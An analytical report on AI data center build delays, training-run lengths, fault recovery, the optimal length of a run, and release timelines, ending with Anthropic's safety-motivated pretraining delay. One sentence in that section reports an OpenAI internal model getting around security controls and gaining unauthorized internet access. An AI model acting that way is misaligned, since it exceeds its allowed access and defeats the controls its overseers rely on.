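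SemiAnalysis puts speculative projects like these in 2028 or later. Over six months, its forecast of what hyperscalers will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its forecast for colocation, where a developer leases space to tenants, changed by less than 5%.

This shows that SemiAnalysis hasn't changed its mind much, not that it was right. Its accuracy is also hard for outsiders to check because the company sells its model rather than publishing it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to call its competitors' data poor. Sightline and Currence are in the research business too, and reporting a striking delay rate brings them attention. Epoch AI is a nonprofit and gives its data away, although it also offers custom research.

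Both sides could be right, because they are measuring different things. Suppose developers announce 12 GW for a year, but 5 GW of it was never realistic and 0.5 GW of the rest slips into the next year. Then 46% of the announced capacity is late, but only 7% of the realistic 7 GW is.

Year-end totals also don't show delays within a single year. Abilene reached a gigawatt about four months later than Epoch AI forecast, but both dates were in 2026, so the delay would not have changed a forecast for the end of that year. It would still matter a lot to a developer that needed a cluster in July.

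### What the autumn 2026 evidence adds

In October the Financial Times reported that at least 47 large US projects had run into serious trouble that year, citing a count by RegLayer, a regulatory intelligence firm. The count reportedly includes projects that were late, withdrawn by their developers or not approved by authorities. Christian (2026) wrote in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* that all 47 had "fallen through", which seems too strong if some were only late.

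Cancellations were probably rising. Relae, another tracker, counted 16 projects that stopped in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren 2026) puts the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.

These counts are hard to compare. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects that opponents delayed or stopped in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That is more than RegLayer found in over nine months, presumably because RegLayer counted only large projects. None of the counts gives the share of 2026 capacity that slipped, so we can't tell from them whether Sightline's estimate was right.

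Other figures support SemiAnalysis's view that the pipeline is full of early-stage projects. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 526 of 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction. Christian reports that Bernstein analysts thought only about 35% of planned facilities were feasible. Goldman Sachs expected about 50% of planned capacity to be built in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026).

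SemiAnalysis's argument about moratoriums has held up less well. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoriums because they mostly affected places with few data centers, such as Maine, which had less than 5 MW planned. But New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers, and in August BloombergNEF estimated that a pause in Texas put 20% of the US pipeline at risk of delay. Walton (2026) reports in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* that the risk would grow the longer the pause lasted. Texas has more of the AI data centers in Epoch AI's database than any other state.

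A project's stage is a better guide to whether its completion date will hold than any industry-wide delay rate. A newly announced project may have no better than an even chance of opening anywhere near its date. A project with a large customer and buildings already under construction will probably open, but could easily be several months late.

### How a delay appeared in Core Scientific's filings

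Knuhtsen and colleagues compared Core Scientific's successive financial reports on the site it was building for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas:

- **Third quarter of 2024.** Core Scientific planned to begin delivering capacity at its CoreWeave sites, including Denton, by the end of June 2025.
- **Fourth quarter of 2024.** It planned to add 70 MW at Denton and to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. It mentioned permitting problems, which it said it had resolved, and design changes for Nvidia's GB200 racks.
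- **Second quarter of 2025.** It attributed further delays to weather and construction, and again pointed to the end of 2025.

A reader who saw only one of these reports could easily miss the delay. The first target was to begin delivery and the second was to reach 250 MW, so the later date looked partly like the result of a larger target. The expansion also made the two schedules harder to compare. By the third report, the end of June 2025 had passed and the explanation had become less specific. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer contributed to the delay.

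The best way to catch this kind of delay is to record every date a company gives, along with the number of megawatts and the exact milestone. A company that stops mentioning a milestone it never reported reaching has probably missed it.

The satellite images from late October 2025 then gave reason to doubt the completion date, because installing and testing the missing chillers would normally take longer than the two months left. At Nebius's New Jersey site, crews were still adding chillers three months after the first ones went up. SemiAnalysis says it warned its clients about Denton before CoreWeave reported its third-quarter results.

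### A checklist, in order

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two of the following, and preferably all three: secured land, a defined source of power and approved permits. The checklist starts with these because a problem with any of them can make the remaining items irrelevant.

1. **Site control.** Look for a completed purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long lease or an exclusivity agreement. The buyer may be a shell company, so check county land records as well as the developer's own name. Without site control, ignore the completion date.

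2. **Power agreement.** Look for a signed agreement that gives a number of megawatts and a date. A place in an interconnection queue isn't enough. For on-site generation, check that the developer has ordered the equipment and has a way to get fuel, since Project Jupiter has fuel cells on order but no gas pipeline. If the power arrives after the announced opening, use the power date.

3. **Permits.** Check whether the authority has issued the construction and air permits or only received the applications. Then compare the number of buildings and generators in the permits with the announcement. A pending hearing, a lawsuit or a local moratorium makes the date much less certain.

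4. **Equipment orders.** Ask whether the developer has paid deposits on transformers, switchgear, generators and chillers, and when they will arrive. Many of these take more than a year, so a developer that hasn't ordered them is unlikely to open within a year unless it can use equipment from another site. Check the accelerators separately, because the company that will own them is often not the developer.

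5. **Financing.** Look for closed loans, committed equity or a customer with good credit. An announced investment total may include money that nobody has committed. If the customer can cancel when the project is late or the developer fails to raise construction money, as Anthropic reportedly can with Nscale, treat the funding as conditional.

6. **Visible cooling equipment.** Once the roof is on, count the chillers or cooling towers and compare their capacity with the promised megawatts. If half the units are in place, assume that the building can support about half its planned computers. A building with no chillers two months before its deadline will almost certainly be late, unless it uses a design like Amazon's that has no visible cooling outside.

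7. **Builder's record.** Compare the developer's earlier announcements with the dates its sites actually opened, using the same milestone for both. First-time developers are building almost half of the US pipeline, according to The Week, and many have no record to check. Even for an experienced builder that passes every other check, add about half to the remaining time. If the announced opening is eight months away, plan for twelve.

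## How long a training run takes

Once a cluster works, the length of a training run is easier to predict than the opening date of a building. It depends on four numbers:

duration = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

An operation is one addition or multiplication. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, mainly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

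The total number of operations in a training run depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count toward the total.

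### Checking the formula on Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta budgeted 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and trained it on up to 16,384 H100s at 38 to 43% utilization. Meta measured utilization against the H100's 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, which is half its 8-bit speed.

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40) = 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days

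The real run took longer. Meta used only half as many GPUs for part of it, and interruptions took up to 10% of the time. Accounting for the interruptions alone raises the estimate to about 75 days.

In Meta's paper, 54 days is only the period over which Meta counted failures, but some people give it as the length of the pretraining run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, says that the pretraining spanned 54 days. At Meta's measured speed and 90% effective time, 16,384 GPUs would do about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 54 days, or 72% of the run's total.

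### A 220,000-chip cluster in 2026

SpaceX added at least 220,000 GB300 chips to Colossus 2 by mid-2026, so a cluster of this size is realistic. NVIDIA lists 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for a rack of 72 GB300s, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per chip. That figure assumes sparsity, so the usable 8-bit peak is half that, 5 × 10¹⁵, and the 16-bit peak is 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

NVIDIA's page doesn't mention sparsity next to these numbers, but other sources support halving them. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, an overview of the previous rack, lists 720 with sparsity and 360 without, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* says the GB300 kept the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) also calculates a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for the GB200 from its clock speed and number of cores.

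Utilization is harder to choose. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), GB300s reached 1,233 trillion operations per second each while training DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model. That is about 25% of the 8-bit peak. The tests used far fewer than 220,000 GPUs and forced the work to spread evenly across the experts, so a real run could be slower. At 25%, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes:

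10²⁷ ÷ (220,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25) = 3.6 million seconds, or 42 days

| Arithmetic and utilization | Run of 10²⁷ operations | Run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit at 40%, as for Llama 3 | 53 days | 263 days |
| 8-bit at 25%, as in the GB300 tests | 42 days | 210 days |
| 8-bit at 40% | 26 days | 132 days |

The smaller run, with 26 times as many operations as Llama 3's, would therefore take one to two months before interruptions, and the larger run would take four to nine months. To finish the larger run in three months at 25% utilization, a developer would need about half a million chips.

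### Documented runs

Recent published runs lasted from about one month to seven:

- **LongCat-Flash.** The Chinese company Meituan pretrained this 560-billion-parameter model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. It used tens of thousands of accelerators, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025).
- **Trinity Large.** The US startup Arcee AI pretrained this model on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, as Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe. Its technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that this took 33 days.
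- **A ByteDance model.** Wan and colleagues describe a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.
- **Salamandra.** The Barcelona Supercomputing Center needed 36 days of effective training for a 2-billion-parameter model and 49 for a 7-billion one. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimated 215 days for a 40-billion one.
- **A Meta model.** Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give no duration for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. But they list 678 unexpected interruptions and a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that implies about 74 days.

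The length of a run depends heavily on the chips available. Atkins estimated that Trinity Large would have taken two to three months on Nvidia's older Hopper chips, by which time "we're in a completely new generation of models".

Trinity Large also shows how far off the formula can be when the assumed utilization is wrong. The model has 13 billion active parameters, so training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, Arcee's cluster would have finished in about a week. It took 33 days, which implies a utilization of about 10%. Very sparse models are hard to run efficiently, and the B300 was new. At the same utilization, a run of 10²⁷ operations on 220,000 GB300s would take about seven months.

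None of these runs comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They generally don't publish the length of a run, the number of chips or the total operations for their newest models, so outsiders have to estimate all three. Epoch AI has a database of more than 3,700 models, but its study of how long frontier runs take uses only 38 models released since 2020. The study's best estimate is that run lengths grew by a factor of 1.4 a year.

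### Interruptions and checkpoints

One faulty chip can stop a large run, so developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the state of its training. After a failure, the system replaces the faulty server, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done after that checkpoint was saved.

On average, a failure wastes half the time between checkpoints plus the time to restart. A cluster that fails every three hours, saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 20 minutes to restart would lose 15 + 20 = 35 minutes out of every 180, or 19% of its time. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, also gives 19% for a three-hour failure interval and 30-minute checkpoints.

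Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected stop every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected stops. Even so, more than 90% of the time went into useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

Later runs on similar or larger clusters lost less time:

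| Run | Unexpected interruptions | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 16,384 GPUs | 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day | More than 90% |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 95 to 97% |
| ByteDance job, 9,600 GPUs | Rate not given | Up to 97% |

ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint after every training step while slowing the run by less than 1%. It keeps backups on other machines, chosen so that one fault is unlikely to destroy both copies, and has spare servers ready to take over.

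Some faults corrupt the arithmetic without stopping the run. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to just seven servers, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. Arcee's new B300s, like the first GB200 racks, had repeated faults, which firmware updates gradually reduced. The Salamandra team started training on a cluster before it entered regular service and lost some time to hardware failures. A developer that starts its main run as soon as a new cluster passes its acceptance tests should allow extra time.

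#### At 100,000 GPUs

Restarting the whole job after each failure is much less efficient on the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and that a full restart takes about 10 minutes, which leaves only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for useful work. Reconnecting the GPUs alone takes about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000. Saving a checkpoint every 30 minutes would be nearly useless, because the cluster would usually fail before the next save.

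Meta's solution is to divide the cluster into replicas, groups of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model and train on different data. After each step the replicas combine their results. If a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others continue after a short pause. A cluster with 12 replicas would spend 8 minutes of each 18-minute cycle at full speed, 7 minutes at eleven-twelfths speed and 3 minutes stopped, which gives 80% effective time.

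Meta tested this once, briefly, on 98,000 H100s. It shut down one replica and brought it back, and the resulting pauses totaled almost five minutes, which would mean about 71% effective time. The three-minute figure assumes two fixes that Meta had not yet retested at full scale.

A failure every 18 minutes also looks too frequent next to Meta's own record. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, which would leave 80% of the time for training even with full restarts. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The 18-minute estimate may still be right, because larger clusters have more network equipment that can fail, but the 44% figure for training time is better read as a pessimistic case.

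The 42-day example run would take 53 days at 80% effective time and about 95 days at 44%. Even larger clusters could in principle use other methods. *SPARe* (2026) simulated 600,000 H100s and found that spreading duplicate work across the groups improved training time by 40 to 50% over existing approaches, but nobody has tried this at that scale.

### The longest run worth doing

A developer could make a run larger by training for longer, but past some point it would do better to start later with more chips. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out where that point is.

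Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date *T* and the computing capacity it can get grows exponentially at rate *g*. If it starts at time *S*, its capacity is proportional to e^(gS), and it can use that capacity for a period of *T* − *S*. The total work is:

W = e^(gS) × (T − S)

To find the best start, set the derivative with respect to *S* to zero:

e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

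The best length is therefore 1/*g*, regardless of the deadline. When capacity doubles every seven months, as it has at the largest single sites, *g* is ln 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.1 per month, and the best run lasts about 10 months.

A developer with 20 months left should wait before starting to train. Waiting one month loses a month of training but provides about 10% more capacity for the other 19 months, which adds the equivalent of almost two months of training. With five months left, the same delay would still lose a month but add less than half a month, so the developer should already have started.

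Better methods are another reason to wait. If they cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, they add ln 3 ÷ 12, or 0.092 per month, to *g*, and the best length falls to 1 ÷ (0.099 + 0.092), or about 5 months. The threefold rate is uncertain, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three to four times a year, and a fourfold rate would shorten the run by only about half a month.

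The choice of growth rate for computing matters more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed a 2.6-fold increase in computing capacity over a year. Epoch AI's study of run lengths instead uses performance per dollar, which grows much more slowly.

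| What grows | Best length, computing only | With threefold gains from methods |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single site, doubling every 7 months | 10 months | 5.2 months |
| Leading systems, doubling every 9 months | 13 months | 5.9 months |
| Computing capacity, 2.6 times a year | 12.6 months | 5.8 months |
| Performance per dollar, 1.35 times a year | 40 months | 8.6 months |

Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months for the last figure. If its trend continues, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027, though it could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies runs of about seven months in late 2026. The published 2025 and 2026 runs are much shorter, except for Salamandra's largest model, which took a long time to train even though it is fairly small. Either the leading laboratories train for much longer than the companies that publish, or the trend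 has slowed.

A run of the ideal length doesn't do much more work than a shorter one. With a seven-month doubling time, the ideal is about ten months. A five-month run does 82% as much work by the deadline, and a 20-month run does only 74%. The five-month run also gives the developer five more months to use its earlier chips for other projects.

The argument also assumes a fixed deadline, which few developers have. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many laboratories start runs at different times, and that in any quarter the laboratory whose run is closest to the ideal length will release the model trained with the most compute. A reply to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post that tests the theory against real runs, also defends about a year as an upper limit. But it says developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share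 they lose by releasing later. That would explain why most documented runs end well before the limit.

A developer that can rent a very large cluster for a few weeks should wait until shortly before its deadline and then train quickly on many chips. This was a reasonable plan for small runs in 2022, but few developers could do it at the frontier in late 2026 because most large clusters were under multi-year contracts.

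### Upgrading during a run

The derivation assumes that a developer keeps the same chips and methods from start to finish. Readers of *The longest training run* objected on the forum LessWrong that a developer can stop at a checkpoint and resume with better chips and methods.

Epoch AI thinks that, with engineering effort, developers can add new chips partway through a run. A growing budget is then no reason to delay the start, because the developer can buy more chips as the money arrives. The only remaining reason to wait is better performance per dollar, so the limit on a run's length rises to 40 months at the rate in the table.

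The limit falls again if chips can be added during a run but the methods stay fixed. Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their article in May 2026 and got 10.2 months using their original growth rates. With the seven-month doubling, the 1.35-fold improvement in performance per dollar and threefold gains from methods, their equation gives about 7 months. Adding chips therefore extends the five-month limit by only about two months.

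Developers change some of their methods during a run. ByteDance started two large jobs with a basic version of its code and kept improving it, which raised utilization by a factor of 1.25 in one and 1.58 in the other. Its system can install new code in about a minute, compared with 8 to 13 minutes for a full restart. Arcee changed how it mixed documents before the last phase of Trinity Large, which made training steadier. A software update also increased its training speed by about 5%.

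Other choices are much harder to reverse. Arcee had to decide how Trinity Large would split text into tokens before it had finished collecting its multilingual data. As a result, the model needs more tokens for Chinese, Japanese and Korean text than some competing models do. The model's size and basic architecture are also hard to change without discarding much of the training.

The assumption of fixed methods is partly wrong, and the true limit on a run's length is probably somewhat above 7 months. A developer would need a special reason to plan a run of more than a year, such as having no way to get more chips.

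### What counts as one run

The formula works best for pretraining, where a developer chooses the number of tokens in advance. Even pretraining runs are rarely continuous. Wan and colleagues report a job on 1,000 GPUs that started 28 times in 10 days because of failures and deliberate changes. Engineers sometimes went back several steps to check that new code gave exactly the same results.

Pretraining also has several stages. ByteDance describes a typical sequence of five: a small test run, general text, data chosen to strengthen particular skills, longer documents, and an optional final stage on selected data. A published duration may cover all of these stages or only the longest one.

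Reinforcement learning makes the boundary less clear. The model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the developer uses the grades to adjust the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design that uses a separate group of chips for each of these jobs. If a server that generates or scores attempts fails, it can restart in under a minute because it holds nothing that needs saving. Only the group that adjusts the model needs checkpoints, so most failures slow the work down without stopping it.

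The usual formula does not predict the length of reinforcement learning well. The model spends much of this stage generating attempts, which uses the chips' arithmetic capacity less efficiently than pretraining does. The developer also has no fixed number of tokens to reach, so it can stop when the model is good enough or continue for as long as the model improves. Arcee gave Trinity Large only a short stage of reinforcement learning because it had used most of its time on the cluster for pretraining.

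Generation can also run on different chips from training, since the two groups of chips mainly exchange text and updated copies of the model. A developer could therefore spread one reinforcement learning run over several clusters and add or remove chips from day to day. We can't infer much from the run's length in days unless we also know how many chips it used.

Published compute totals often leave out unsuccessful work. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for the released model, which would take a little over four days on 512 GPUs. But the total excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches, and the reinforcement learning entry covers only the run that produced the released version. Arcee also had unstable runs before the one that succeeded. A developer booking a cluster needs time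 for these attempts as well as for the final run.

### Training across several sites

A single run can also use more than one building. The 98,000 H100s in Meta's test were in four nearby buildings on one network. Signals took about 30 times as long to travel between buildings as within a rack, so Meta kept each replica in one building, where its GPUs could exchange data constantly. The replicas only had to communicate across buildings to combine their results after each step.

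This didn't seem to cost much speed. Each GPU reached about 450 trillion operations per second, or 45% of the H100's 16-bit peak, slightly better than for Llama 3. (If Meta used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, the true utilization was lower.)

Sites in different regions are harder to combine. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, each replica produces about 4 terabytes of 16-bit updates per step. Sending them every 20 seconds, the length of a normal step in Meta's test, requires about 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth. A developer would need dedicated fiber between the sites, or a method that combines updates less often without making the model worse.

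Power shortages give developers a reason to spread training over several locations. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system would need 9 GW by 2030 if past trends continued, and they expect companies to respond this way. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep up the same growth.

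A training run spread over several sites finishes when their combined operations reach the total it needs, counting each site from the day it joins. Suppose a developer has 110,000 GB300s in service and expects another 110,000 in 60 days. At 25% utilization, the first group can do 71% of a 10²⁷-operation run before the second arrives, and the two groups together need another 12 days to finish it. Ignoring interruptions, the run ends on day 72, compared with day 102 if the developer waited for both groups before starting.

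## From finished pretraining to released model, and on to the next run

A newly pretrained model, called a base model, can continue text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers usually need one to seven more months to turn it into a product.

### After pretraining

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning the model on examples of the behavior the developer wants, followed by reinforcement learning. Company staff and outside specialists test what the model can do, whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and whether it stays within its instructions. Many developers then give access to their own employees first, then to selected customers, and finally to the public.

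These steps overlap. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* describes employees of Musk's companies using xAI's Grok 4.5 while reinforcement learning was still improving it. Safety testers can also start early, on checkpoints. annawang notes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) that a fixed testing period could start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is similar enough to the model the company ends up using. "30 days of testing" could therefore include days before training ended.

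OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely say when pretraining finished, so few models have dates for both ends of this stage:

| Model | Pretraining finished | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Early January 2025, according to Musk | February 17, 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | By May 2026, according to Musk | Planned for mid-June 2026 | About 2 to 6 weeks planned, if pretraining ended in May |

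OpenAI used the seven months before GPT-4's release for safety research, further training and tests by more than 50 outside experts. The Grok 4.5 dates are less certain. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) gives the mid-June target, and IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) described Grok 4.5 as xAI's existing model by July 18. If xAI released it between those dates, the actual interval was at most 11 weeks.

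Six weeks is therefore possible, but both recent examples come from xAI, which also builds its data centers unusually fast. A more cautious company could easily take several months.

Test results can also hold up a release indefinitely. By November 2026 Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model pending further testing, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

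### From cluster to model at xAI

xAI took 168 days to get from announcing Colossus 1 to releasing Grok 3. Its next large cluster has been running for more than twice as long, and Grok 5 is still not out.

| Start of the count | Grok 3, on Colossus 1 | Grok 5, on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First work at the site | 299 days | More than 640 days so far |
| Cluster announced or first in service | 168 days | More than 410 days so far |
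| Training begins | About 200 to 230 days | Probably at least 240 days so far |

Grok 3's number is larger in the last row than in the second because xAI began training in July 2024, before it announced the full cluster.

xAI hasn't given a clear start date for Grok 5's training. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk said on April 8, 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5. If it is either of them, training began between October 19, 2025, when the first cluster entered service, and April 8.

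In November 2025, Musk described Grok 5 as a 6-trillion-parameter model, and xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. A year later, he said it might surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in two or three months. That points to January or February 2027, at least nine months after the planned release.

The training computation alone probably doesn't explain the delay. If the 6-trillion-parameter model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token and trains on 100 trillion tokens, it would need 6 × (6 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. At 25% utilization, the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 could do that in about 30 days. A model that used all its parameters for every token would take ten months, but few recent large models work that way.

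xAI made other choices that could have taken time. Its engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training, reinforcement learning and running models, according to 新智元. In August Musk said that xAI also planned to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years. SpaceX has also rented out a lot of its hardware. Its agreement with Anthropic covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, equal to almost half of the roughly 670,000 that the two Memphis sites had by June.

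xAI wasn't idle in the meantime. It finished the 1.5-trillion-parameter base model for Grok 4.5 by May, and Musk expected a 2-trillion-parameter model, Grok 4.6, to finish its initial training in late July. Several versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing by early December. A working cluster makes new models possible, but the developer may use it for other models first.

### Release dates and training runs

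OpenAI and Anthropic each released a major model about every ten weeks in 2025. This table leaves out most smaller models and minor updates. The gap is the number of days since the same company's previous entry.

| Company | Model | Date in 2025 | Gap | What the company disclosed about the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 27 | – | New and larger |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 16 | 48 | Not identified, but more reinforcement learning |
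| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 7 | 113 | Not identified |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 12 | 97 | Same data cutoff as GPT-5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 11 | 29 | Later data cutoff |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24 | – | Not identified |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 22 | 87 | Not identified |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5 | 75 | An upgrade to Opus 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29 | 55 | Not identified |
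| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24 | 56 | Not identified |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro, experimental | February 5 | – | Not identified |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental | March 25 | 48 | Improved |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, preview | November 18 | 238 | New |

The average gap between releases was 72 days at OpenAI, 68 at Anthropic and 143 at Google, but many releases don't require a new pretraining run. A developer can give an existing base model more reinforcement learning and newer data, then release the result under a new version number. Of the 13 releases, the companies clearly described only three as having a new or improved base model: GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

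A model's data cutoff, the date of the newest text it learned from, can help show whether it came from a new pretraining run. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have the same cutoff, September 30, 2024, so they probably share a base model. GPT-5.2's cutoff is 11 months later, so OpenAI trained it on newer text. But OpenAI could have done that by training an old base model further, so the later cutoff doesn't prove there was a new run.

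Version numbers are even less useful for telling whether a release has a new base model. Google says Gemini 3, which followed Gemini 2.5, is not a modification of an earlier model. xAI also changed base models between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, and the new one has a third more parameters.

Even if we count only new base models, we can't tell how long each run took, because a company can train several at once. xAI's two base models were due to finish two to three months apart, but each could have taken longer than that to train.

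Anthropic kept up its pace of releases in autumn 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Three weeks later, it announced that it had put off its next pretraining run.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

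Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers needed to copy it) and improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches human intentions). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

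Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, lists the work planned for those weeks. Anthropic will fix security vulnerabilities, set up restricted clusters for sensitive models, replace some outside software with its own, and clean pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. More than 100 technical employees are moving from the teams that train and run models to safety and security, in addition to dozens who moved earlier.

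Other research continues during the delay, and Amodei wrote that this smaller-scale work would let Anthropic recover "some (but far from all)" of the time lost. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that a full pause in AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to set this wait at 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build on one another, each helping to make a better one. It need not delay a public release, since Anthropic can keep testing and preparing the model during that time.

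It is unclear when the 14 days start. If they start when pretraining ends, the wait could be over before post-training is finished. annawang proposes a stricter rule, under which the wait starts when a company files a digital fingerprint of the exact version with an auditor.

OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized internet access. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

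One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. That is possible given the recent releases, but Amodei says the company had planned to start the run in November, and moving more than 100 people to other work is a real sacrifice.

If Anthropic starts pretraining in mid-January 2027 and takes three months, it will have a base model in mid-April. Grok 3 was released six weeks after pretraining ended, and GPT-4 seven months after. A gap within that range would put Anthropic's release between the end of May and mid-November.

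### The estimate of two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The group uses a computer model of AI research in which progress depends on human researchers, AI systems and computing capacity. In the model, better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) adjusted their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to fit an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

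Forecasters can estimate a policy's effect by simulating the future with and without it and comparing the dates when AI reaches a given level. Because the inputs are uncertain, they repeat this with many values and report the median.

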